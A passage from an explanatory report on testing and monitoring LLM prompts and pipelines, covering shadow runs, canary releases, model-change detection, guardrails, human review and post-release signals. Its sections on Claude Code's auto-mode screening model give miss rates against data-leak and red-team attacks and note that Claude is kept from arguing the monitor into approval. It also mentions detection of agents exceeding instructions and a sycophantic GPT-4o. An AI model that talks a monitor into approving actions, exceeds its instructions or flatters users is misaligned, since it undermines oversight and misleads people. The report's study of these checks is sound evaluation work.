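Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added text instead of removing it, to test whether general advice improves a prompt. The experiment used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 30 cases for each of three tasks: extracting data as JSON, answering questions from a supplied text with citations, and following instructions about format or refusal. Each model ran once on each case under five prompts:

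- Baseline: the task's own prompt with a minimal system prompt.
- Wrapper: the baseline plus a short reminder to follow instructions.
- Rules: the baseline plus generic rules at the end of the user's prompt.
- Full: the baseline plus a complete "improved" system prompt.
- Compatible: the baseline plus general guidance that explicitly preserves the task's own rules on format and sources.

Code graded the outputs, and a case passed only if it met every condition. These are the passes out of 30:

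| Task and model | Baseline | Wrapper | Rules | Full | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction, Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Cited answers, Llama 3 | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Cited answers, Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions, Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

With the generic rules, Qwen 2.5 went from 4 passes to 22 on extraction but from 26 to 9 on cited answers. A team that tested only extraction would have released the rules without seeing the drop on cited answers. Llama 3 did slightly better on cited answers with the same rules, so results on one model may not carry over to another. The Claude Code team now keeps different system prompts for different models.

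Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Commey counts Llama 3's fall from 19 to 16 on cited answers as a decline, but McNemar's test would give a p-value of at least 0.25 no matter how many individual cases changed result. For Qwen 2.5's fall from 26 to 9, the p-value would always be below 0.001, although the cases were not fully independent because Commey generated many of them from templates.

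An earlier version of the experiment, which Commey reports in an appendix, gave the opposite result on extraction. Llama 3 passed all 20 cases with the baseline prompt and 18 with the improved one. The later version counts any output with text around the JSON as a failure, which probably explains much of the reversal. Whether the longer prompt is an improvement may therefore depend on whether the next program in the pipeline can handle that extra text.

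The checks on cited answers tested for citation markers and expected words, not whether the claims were true. Both models are also far weaker than today's best, so the effects may differ in size in a current product. But Anthropic's word limit shows that a harmless-looking line can make a leading model perform worse too.

### Silent runs

Once a change has passed the suite, the makers can run the new prompt on live emails and log its summaries while the agents keep seeing those from the old version. This silent run, also called a shadow deployment, tests the prompt on the emails customers are sending now, including kinds missing from the suite. It also shows how long the new version takes under real load and how much it costs.

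Both versions receive the same emails, so this is another paired comparison. The makers need to grade only the summaries that differ in substance. If 3% differed, at about 1,300 emails a day, they would have about 40 emails to grade each day. If the makers can't read the emails, code can still count how often the two versions give different urgency labels, but that count doesn't show which label is right.

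A silent run roughly doubles the model bill while it lasts, and it can't show how agents react to the new summaries. It also works less well for chatbots, because the user's next message responds to the old version's reply. If a pipeline can issue refunds, code must stop the silent version from issuing them too, so everything that depends on a completed refund goes untested.

### Gradual release and A/B tests

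In a gradual release, or canary release, a small share of users get the new version first. Commey suggests sending it 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours and returning to the old version immediately if the measurements get worse. This limits the damage from a bad change and catches dramatic failures, such as output that the next program can't read, but it detects rare failures poorly. For the support tool, 5% of traffic for two days is about 130 emails. If the failure rate had doubled from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, the makers would expect 1.3 bad summaries instead of 0.7.

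After its Claude Code failures, Anthropic promised gradual releases and "soak periods" for any change that might make the model less capable. During a soak period, the change runs for a while before Anthropic releases it more widely. A longer wait allows more time to find faults that are slow to appear, such as the bug that affected only sessions left idle for an hour.

An A/B test also divides the users, but it is meant to measure a difference. Code randomly assigns each shop to the old or new version, and the makers compare an outcome, such as the share of summaries that agents edit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 5% to 6%, they would need about 8,000 summaries in each group, which would take 12 days of the tool's entire traffic. They would need even more if summaries from the same shop tend to be alike.

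An A/B test can reveal effects that nobody thought to write a test case for. For example, it might show that agents answer faster when the request is a single word. But the test can miss bad outputs, because an agent who believes a wrong summary won't edit it, and the users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. The makers should therefore also grade a random sample of summaries from each group.

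After everyone has the new version, the makers should keep the old one available behind a setting they can switch at once. Switching back prevents further bad summaries, but it doesn't correct those that agents have already acted on. Switching may be slow if the prompt is part of a phone app, because users have to install an update. It may be impossible if the old prompt depended on a model the provider has since retired.

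### Changes the author did not make

Developers can avoid some unexpected model changes by pinning, which means requesting a specific version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name that the provider can point at its newest model. They can then test the next version before switching. Testing is worthwhile even if the new model is better overall, because its output may not follow a format that other code relies on.

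*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found many such problems in a small manual comparison of Claude models. Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python. When a prompt was missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while several newer models returned empty JSON because of security concerns. In another test, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, but one failure could equally be ordinary variation.

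Pinning has limits because the provider can change the serving software under a pinned model, as Anthropic did when it introduced three bugs in 2025, and eventually retires old versions. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It announced the switch in a public changelog, but a developer who didn't read it could have kept requesting the old model without realising that the requests were going to a different one.

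In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that this took thousands of queries and that the versions were already known to be different. A developer with a pinned model needs a test that can detect a change made under the same name and is cheap enough to repeat every hour.

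Chauvin and colleagues use log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these numbers for the likeliest tokens. They fluctuate slightly from one identical request to the next, so the test compares averages:

1. Send the letter "x" repeatedly in two different periods, asking for one token each time.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each period, find the difference between the two periods for each token, and average the sizes of these differences.
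3. Pool the replies, split them into two random groups many times, and count how often the random groups differ by at least as much. If they rarely do, the model has probably changed.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running part of a benchmark. The researchers then monitored 189 API endpoints (particular models at particular providers) for more than four months, using a stricter rule to avoid false alarms. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host.

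Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier changes; two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. One of the two that replied, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The method also requires log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the output. It works by finding "border inputs", short prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. The method relies on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. If two tokens' scores differ by δ and the temperature is τ, the odds between them are e^(δ/τ) to 1. A tie gives even odds at any temperature. But at a temperature of 0.01, a tiny change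 that moves the scores 0.05 apart makes the odds about 148 to 1, so one of the two replies nearly disappears.

To find border inputs, the researchers send random short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one reply. They monitored 53 fairly cheap endpoints for 23 days, using up to five border inputs per endpoint and taking three samples of each a day. Eight endpoints had changes that lasted at least four days, including the one that Together AI had redirected. Checking every hour instead would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

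For an open-weight model, a developer can also compare the API's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents such a test, designed to work even if a dishonest provider substitutes another model on only some requests.

None of these tests can establish whether a change matters. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that text alone can show that a served model behaves differently from the advertised one, but not which component changed or whether anyone meant to change it. The difference may also improve the product's results, so when a detector finds one, the makers still need to rerun their regression suite.

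They should also rerun it on a schedule, because the detectors can miss changes that matter. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did at first, a detector that sends one request an hour would hit it about once every five days and would probably treat that reply as noise. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* recommends running evaluations regularly after launch and after every significant change. Even a few hundred cases might miss such a rare fault, but they would catch a large drop in the quality of the summaries.

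### How much testing is worth the delay?

Testing can take up much of a project's budget. *We need better evals for LLM applications* describes projects that cost very little to develop until the evaluations began, and notes that a run of 1,000 examples can take tens of minutes or hours. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) presents an evaluation system at the video-editing company Descript that replays real users' projects and produces results in under six hours for each change of model. People's time can cost more than the computing. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Willison quotes Hamel Husain, who co-teaches a course on the subject, as saying that error analysis and evaluation took up 60–80% of development time on his projects.

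Some developers think most teams should skip formal evaluations. hacktrace's *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't* argues that they need "logging, QA, and taste" instead. Its writer argues this against commercial interest, as the head of a startup that raised money to sell evaluation tools. Raindrop, which sells monitoring and so benefits from the claim, argues that "the truth increasingly lives in production". Developers who take this view try a change themselves, release it quickly, watch what happens, and switch back if it goes wrong.

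According to Anthropic, the Claude Code team first made rapid changes based on feedback from staff and users. It added evaluations later, beginning with narrow matters such as concision and file edits. Anthropic argues that without evaluations, a team can't tell whether users' reports that the product feels worse reflect a real regression or noise. Such a team has to wait for complaints, reproduce each problem by hand, and hope that the fix doesn't break anything else.

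The Claude Code team runs large sets of coding tests, but Wu told Willison that the team doesn't "have complete confidence" that a system prompt edit improves the product. It is adding tests for annoying model behaviors, such as telling users to go to sleep or stopping after two parts of a five-part task to ask whether to continue. The team learns about many of these behaviors from complaints, so its formal testing still depends on users.

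Fast rollback helps only if somebody notices the problem quickly. Claude Code's developers use their own product every day, and their customers are programmers who can describe a fault in detail. The support tool's makers don't answer emails for clothing shops, and the agents who do may not notice a wrong summary. If the new line broke summaries at the 3% rate found in the 500-email test, it would break about 40 a day, or 1,200 if the makers took a month to find out. Running those 500 cases before release might delay the change by a few hours. Rollback is even less useful to the developer of an app that sends no data back, because the developer wouldn't know when to use it.

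Hands-on testing is more reasonable when the author uses the product heavily and mistakes are easy to undo. Other teams can save time by running a small test suite on every change and a broad one only on changes that seem risky. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for the small suite. But risky changes can be hard to recognise. For example, a word limit seemed safe to Anthropic, which now says it will run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

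## What can be done about a bad output while the pipeline is running?

Even if the support tool just meets its target, the shops will get about 200 bad summaries a month. Nobody will read all 40,000 summaries, but code or a second model can check each one before it reaches a support agent. This runtime check can work even when the prompt author sees no outputs. For example, an app that reports nothing to its developer can still check a summary on the phone and withhold it if it fails the check.

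### Four kinds of check

The strictest checks catch the fewest kinds of failure, and an enforced output format is the strictest of all. It uses constrained decoding, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes as filtering the tokens a model can choose so that its output obeys set rules. As with Apple's guided generation, this prevents an invalid urgency label but not an incorrect one. A strict format can also hide a problem. If an email is empty, the support tool still has to pick "low", "medium" or "high", so its makers should add a fourth label, "unclear".

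Assertions in code can check an output against facts the pipeline already holds, such as the price a customer paid when the output proposes a refund. They are much worse at judging meaning. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a text pattern-matching check on deliberately difficult cases. About 73% of the outputs it blocked were real violations, and it caught 69% of all violations. The paper warns against applying these figures to ordinary traffic, where nobody had measured the rates.

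A third option is to compare the output with source documents. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes methods that check a model's statements against databases, encyclopedias and other trusted sources. Such a check might have caught the login policy that Cursor's support bot invented, since no document could have supported it, and the Air Canada chatbot's answer, which contradicted the page it linked to. But it can't detect an error in the documents, and it can easily miss an omission, because every statement in an incomplete summary may be true.

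*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a detector on answers that people had already checked. Hallucinations appeared in 34.9% of all the answers and in 80.8% of those the detector flagged. The detector missed 203 faulty answers, so they never reached the model that repaired the flagged ones. It is unclear how well the repairs worked, because the paper measured them with model judges that often disagreed with one another.

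The broadest check is a second model, often called a guardrail model, that screens the output. It can look for anything a prompt can describe, including a missing complaint or a patronising tone, but it makes the same sorts of mistakes as any model judge. The user also has to wait while it runs. *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production* (Niknazar, Haley and colleagues, 2024), an early account from a school platform, describes a guardrail model with a target of one second for a typical request. The model caught 80.8% of inappropriate text and wrongly flagged 7.6% of acceptable text.

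### How well do screening models work?

Newer screening models vary widely. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found that some blocked large amounts of safe content while others let too much unsafe content through. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten and found that they did much worse on new prompts than on those from public benchmarks, possibly because the benchmarks had leaked into their training data. A prompt author therefore can't choose a screening model from its published scores alone. *CorrectGuard* (2026) makes the same point about security guardrails and tries to estimate how often a guardrail is right when nobody is allowed to label examples from real traffic.

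The most detailed figures for a widely used product come from Claude Code. It used to ask users to approve each command that might do damage. In "auto mode", a screening model decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the screening model sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's own explanations, so Claude can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic has published several miss rates for this check, and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports one from an outside test:

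| Dangerous actions in the test | Share the check missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the check | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 17% |
| Risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks | 81% |

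The tests used different versions of the check, but the kind of case probably matters more. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. The ambiguous tasks required many such judgements about authorisation. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%.

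### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a pipeline produces a million outputs, of which 0.5% are bad. A check catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones:

| | Check flags it | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Good outputs | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

The check is useful, since only about 1 in 2,000 of the outputs that get through is bad, instead of 1 in 200. But only about 18% of its alarms are real (4,500/24,400), because good outputs are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms.

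Catching more of the bad outputs would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. If the check caught all 5,000 bad outputs, that share would be about 20%. If it still caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged only 0.2% of good outputs, the share would be 69%.

An alarm is more likely to be real when failures are common. *StepShield* (2026) tested ways of detecting AI agents that go beyond their instructions, on a test set where 8.1% of cases were bad. A model judge caught 95.4% of the bad cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, so about 60% of its alarms were real. With the same error rates, only about 8% would be real if 0.5% of cases were bad. Fixed patterns caught 86% of the bad cases but flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so only 9% of their alarms were real.

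Anthropic reduces false alarms in auto mode by screening actions in two stages. A model first checks each action quickly and blocks anything doubtful. It then reconsiders only the blocked actions, reasoning before it answers. On 10,000 real actions, the first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the second stage also released some that the first had rightly blocked.

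### What should happen after an alarm?

The right response to a bad output depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for Taiwanese users, reports that false alarms in real use made the product noticeably worse and raised maintenance costs.

Retrying helps when a failure happens by chance. If the support tool misreads an email every time, each retry only gives the check another chance to miss the mistake. With a check that catches 90% of bad summaries, four attempts would let a bad one through up to 34% of the time (1 − 0.9^4), so retries need a limit. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if it is running without one.

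A pipeline can also fall back to a fixed message. The support tool could show "No summary available, please read the email", which does little harm because the agent has the email anyway. With the error rates above, agents would see this message about 980 times a month, and about 800 of the hidden summaries would have been fine. Reading those 800 emails, at a minute each, would waste perhaps 13 hours a month across all the shops. The same false alarms would do much more harm if each one delayed a customer's refund.

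A chatbot's users often have no email or document to read instead, so the chatbot may have to decline to answer and tell them where to ask. Aesthetify could have made its chatbot decline every question about its doctors' qualifications. Visitors would have lost some correct answers, but the clinic could have listed the qualifications on an ordinary web page.

The remaining option, passing the case to a person, is the slowest and most expensive. It makes sense when a wrong answer would have serious consequences and declining to answer would leave the user stuck.

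### Answering only when confident

A pipeline can also decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, but the threshold is hard to choose. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method for setting it so that the error rate among accepted cases stays below a chosen level. They applied the method to model judges that pick the better of two texts, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the human choice. The support tool could use the same method to choose which summaries to show.

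1. People label a calibration set, and the model gives a verdict and a confidence score for each case in it.
2. Starting from a very strict threshold, code counts the errors among the cases whose confidence is at least that high. It then calculates the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on their error rate.
3. Code lowers the threshold in small steps for as long as this limit stays below the permitted error rate, and keeps the last threshold that passes.
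4. In use, the pipeline accepts cases at or above the threshold and declines the rest, or passes them to a stronger model with its own threshold.

The method needs a reliable confidence score. Jung and colleagues found that models were overconfident when asked to state their confidence, and that the probability a model assigned to its own verdict was no better. Instead, they showed the model a few choices made by one human annotator and asked for its verdict, then repeated this with other annotators' choices and averaged the results. The score is low when these simulated annotators disagree.

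In the main experiments, they used 500 calibration cases and allowed a 10% chance of missing the target. They started with a small, cheap model and moved to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 when confidence was too low. Each result comes from 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test cases:

| Task and method | Target agreement with people | Cases accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
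| Summaries: GPT-4 judges everything | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Summaries: GPT-4, with a threshold set from the raw error rate | 90% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Summaries: full method | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat replies: GPT-4 judges everything | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Chat replies: full method | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The method met the target about nine times in ten when it used the upper limit, compared with about half the time when it used the raw error rate. However, it declined to judge more than a third of Jung and colleagues' cases. People agreed less on the declined cases (81.5%) than on the accepted ones (90.2%), so the method was at least declining harder questions.

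A much lower error rate needs more calibration cases. The support tool's makers would still need 598 error-free summaries to back their claim of 1 in 200, but now only accepted summaries would count. If the tool declined 30% of emails, people would have to grade about 850.

The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues still met their target in more than 90% of runs when the replies came from models that were absent from the calibration set. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a change in question difficulty did more damage. They set a threshold for science questions split equally between easy, medium and hard, with a permitted error rate of 10%, and then made half of the test questions hard. The small model Qwen3-4B exceeded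 the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% in an ordinary random split. The guarantee had therefore failed, although the model's average error rate was still just under the limit, at 9.9%.

Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions prevented these violations for Qwen3-4B and one of the two other models. But splitting cases into groups can mean declining far more of them. In a test without the shift, Salem and colleagues' full method answered 48% of questions with Qwen3-4B, compared with 85% for a single threshold. With a single threshold, the support tool could have a low error rate overall but a high one for customers who write in dialect. Its makers would need labelled emails from those customers to find out.

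Confidence scores can fail too. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, a reply to Jung and colleagues, points out that a model's confidence may not fall as the risk of disagreement with people rises. If the support tool is most confident when it is wrong about a refund, for example, no threshold will separate the good summaries from the bad. The paper proposes training a separate model to estimate confidence.

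### How reliable are human reviewers?

Products often send the remaining cases to a person, assuming the person will notice what the software missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a test of this assumption with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, testers saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

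Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. Still, Anthropic's data from real use also suggests that people often approve commands without much thought. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before a larger piece of work. People may review more carefully when there are fewer decisions and each is plainly important.

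Even professional experts can miss errors when they review outputs. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patients. Four drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of these on average, and only one dealt with all four, yet 90% considered the drafts trustworthy.

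*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when the supposed AI suggested the wrong category. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product would probably be wrong less often, which might make its users even less watchful.

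Human review can work well in other conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that people reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, possibly because the drafts had so many errors that the reviewers expected to find them. The paper adds that omissions are especially hard to spot, which is a problem for anyone checking summaries.

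Requiring more review can make a pipeline less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer of 125 mostly difficult agent actions who becomes less reliable after the first 25 reviews. When the reviewer had to approve every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software sent only the riskiest 64% to the reviewer, 42% got through. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tired, so a real team can't use the simulation to decide how many cases to send, but it does show how unnecessary reviews can use up the attention that a dangerous case needs.

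Reviewing also takes time that the product was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts gave doctors more editing to do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

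*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, therefore treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. The support tool's makers could add a few summaries with known errors to the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers catch. They could also show reviewers where errors are likely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was deliberately wrong in three. Doctors scored significantly higher if they were told how accurate ChatGPT usually is and saw a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on assessments from three other models.

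### Limiting what an unchecked output can do

Software and people will both miss some bad outputs, so a prompt author should also limit the damage a missed one can do. This is especially useful when the failure rate is uncertain, because a firm limit on losses holds whatever the rate is.

If the makers let the support tool issue refunds, they could use code to limit it to $30 per refund and $600 a day per shop. Larger refunds would go to a person. Even if a new model approved every request, a shop could lose at most $600 a day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that people approve individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and otherwise monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong.

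Reversible actions need less checking. Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a check by the screening model, because developers can review the changes and undo them with version control. At the other extreme, auto mode is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. The support tool's makers could hold each refund for a day so that an agent has time to cancel it. A delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice the mistake in time.

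Holding replies as drafts is a weaker protection than it appears, because it depends on how carefully the reviewer reads them. A reply that waits for an agent to press "send" can't do harm by itself, but the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation were also reviewing drafts.

Some harm can't be capped in dollars or undone. Jake Moffatt bought flights after reading Air Canada's wrong answer, and a later correction couldn't change that decision. To limit the harm from wrong urgency labels, the support tool's makers could use the label only to move emails up from their normal place in the queue. They could also have code send any email that mentions smoke, fire or injury straight to an agent, whatever label the model gives it. These rules would sometimes put a harmless email first, but a single wrong label couldn't send a dangerous email to the back of the queue.

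## What can be learned after release without reading users' conversations?

The makers of the support tool promised to notice within three days if its failure rate doubled from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. Runtime checks and refund limits reduce the damage from bad summaries, but they don't show whether bad summaries have become more common. To find out, the makers have to measure how the tool performs while shops are using it, possibly without reading any customer's email.

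### Operational records

Any pipeline can record how many requests failed, how long each took, how many tokens the model read and wrote, and how much they cost. These records contain no user text, so few privacy rules restrict them. They reveal outages within minutes, as well as JSON that the next program can't read, but they are poor evidence of quality. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while those responses become less relevant or less safe.

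Counts of what the model produced are more useful. Suppose 8% of emails normally get the "high" urgency label, and one day the share falls to 3%. If the emails are as long as usual, in the same languages and from the same shops, the cause is probably a change in the pipeline, not in the customers, and the makers can rerun their regression suite the same day. But the count can't show which labels were right, and a fault that turned refunds into exchanges might not change the share of "high" labels.

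The makers also need to record which prompt, model version and retrieved orders produced each output. Otherwise, as Naveed and colleagues note, they can't tell whether a poor answer came from missing material, irrelevant material or the model's poor use of good material. These records are often stored in different places. The support tool's clean-up code, order search and model may run on three companies' servers, so the makers need a shared request number to link the records.

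### Grading a sample

The most direct signal is a random sample of live outputs, graded by people or by a model judge. The size of the sample determines how long a fault can go unnoticed. Let p₀ be the normal failure rate and p₁ the higher rate that a team wants to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of noticing the rise, the number of outputs to grade is roughly:

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

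The two constants come from the normal distribution, which has 5% of its area above 1.645 and 10% above 1.282. For a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the formula gives about 1,200 outputs, even if the grader never makes a mistake. In that sample, a team would expect about 12 failures at the old rate and 24 at the new one, and would raise an alert at about 18.

Suppose a product has 50,000 outputs a day, so the rise adds 500 failures a day:

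| Outputs graded per day | Days to grade 1,200 | Extra failures in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 12,000 |
| 200 | 6 | 3,000 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 500 |

The delay can be longer if the rise begins halfway through a six-day batch, because the team may not notice until the end of the next batch, nine days later. A team that runs this test every six days should expect about three false alarms a year. Larger faults are much easier to catch. If the failure rate jumped to 10%, a team that graded 200 outputs a day would find about 20 failures on the first day instead of the usual 2.

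The support tool's makers set themselves the harder task of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%. This takes about 2,400 perfectly graded summaries, and the tool produces only about 4,000 in three days. To grade 2,400 in that time, people would have to read 800 a day, which is more than 13 hours' work at a minute each.

A model judge could grade all 4,000, but its mistakes add noise. The judge in the earlier example, which wrongly rejects 2% of good summaries and catches 60% of bad ones, would need about 24,000 summaries to detect the same rise, or 18 days of the tool's entire traffic. If it caught every bad summary but its false rejection rate stayed at 2%, it would need about 9,400. If it still caught only 60% of bad summaries but wrongly rejected just 0.2% of good ones, it would need about 5,900, or four and a half days of traffic. To detect changes in a rare failure, the makers should therefore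 reduce the judge's false rejections first.

These figures assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. Even if they don't, a sudden change in its rejection rate is a reason to investigate.

### Ratings and complaints

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button costs almost nothing to run, and a user who presses it may agree to send the text along, but few people may bother. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attendee at one of them said pop-up surveys and similar requests were "likely to be ignored" or answered only by unhappy people. The report also cites work noting that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much trouble or they don't know they can.

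The attendee's remark is an impression from practice, not a measured response rate. A team can measure its own rate by dividing the number of ratings by the number of outputs, but it can't see how users who didn't leave a rating would have rated their outputs.

Suppose 5% of the support tool's 40,000 monthly summaries annoy the agent who reads them. If agents rate 10% of the summaries that annoy them and 1% of the others, the makers get 200 bad ratings and 380 good ones. About 34% of the ratings are bad, nearly seven times the true share of annoying summaries. If the makers then enlarge the rating button and agents rate twice as many of the summaries that don't annoy them, the figure falls to 21%, even though the summaries are no better than before.

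Ratings can also make a product look better than it is. An agent who believes a wrong summary has no reason to complain, and the customer harmed by it never sees the rating button. Even an accurate rating measures only whether the user liked the output, which is how a sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's A/B test.

When failures are rare, there may be too few ratings to reveal a trend. At the target rate, the tool produces 200 bad summaries a month. If agents notice a quarter of them and report a tenth of those, the makers receive five reports. If the failure rate doubled, they would expect ten. Even after a full month, an alarm set at ten reports would miss the doubling almost half the time.

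User reports are more useful for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are. A single complaint about an invented product can give the makers a new criterion and a new regression test. Users were also the first to notice most of the faults described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's post-mortems.

### Indirect signs

Users also leave evidence without meaning to. They may repeat a question in different words, abandon a session, or delete the text they were given. The makers of the support tool could count how often agents open the original email, change the urgency label, or edit the summary. These counts cover everyone, including people who never press a rating button.

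*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, a Google study by Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), covered 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images, without any person reading a prompt or seeing a picture. A model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, including whether the user had discarded an image and started again with nearly the same prompt, and whether the user had asked for a small change. The researchers used the answers to describe how people work with the tool, not to measure failure.

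That caution is sensible, because a repeated prompt can mean that the first picture was wrong or that the user wanted several to choose from. An abandoned session is also ambiguous, since satisfied users leave too. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a Stanford group reports that friction was common when people worked with Claude, but often helped them clarify what they wanted. An Oxford group found that people pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed, but a refusal may be correct.

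An indirect sign is in effect a very inaccurate judge. Suppose agents open the original email after 60% of bad summaries and 10% of good ones. If the failure rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the share of emails opened would rise from 10.25% to 10.5%. By the formula above, the makers would need about 127,000 summaries to detect this increase, which is more than three months of traffic. They could estimate the 60% and 10% by grading a few hundred summaries for shops that allow it. Naveed and colleagues list validating such proxies as work the field still has to do.

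Some signs are more closely tied to the outcome that matters. If a customer writes again within a week to ask for the same refund, the first email was probably handled badly, and code can count repeat emails without a person reading them. But the agent may have caused the problem rather than the summary, and the makers have to wait a week for each result.

### Clio: summaries of many conversations

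All the signals so far require someone to know what to count, so they could miss a new kind of email, such as a thread in which a couple disagree about a refund. A model can read many conversations and report what they are about, so people see the patterns without seeing the text.

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

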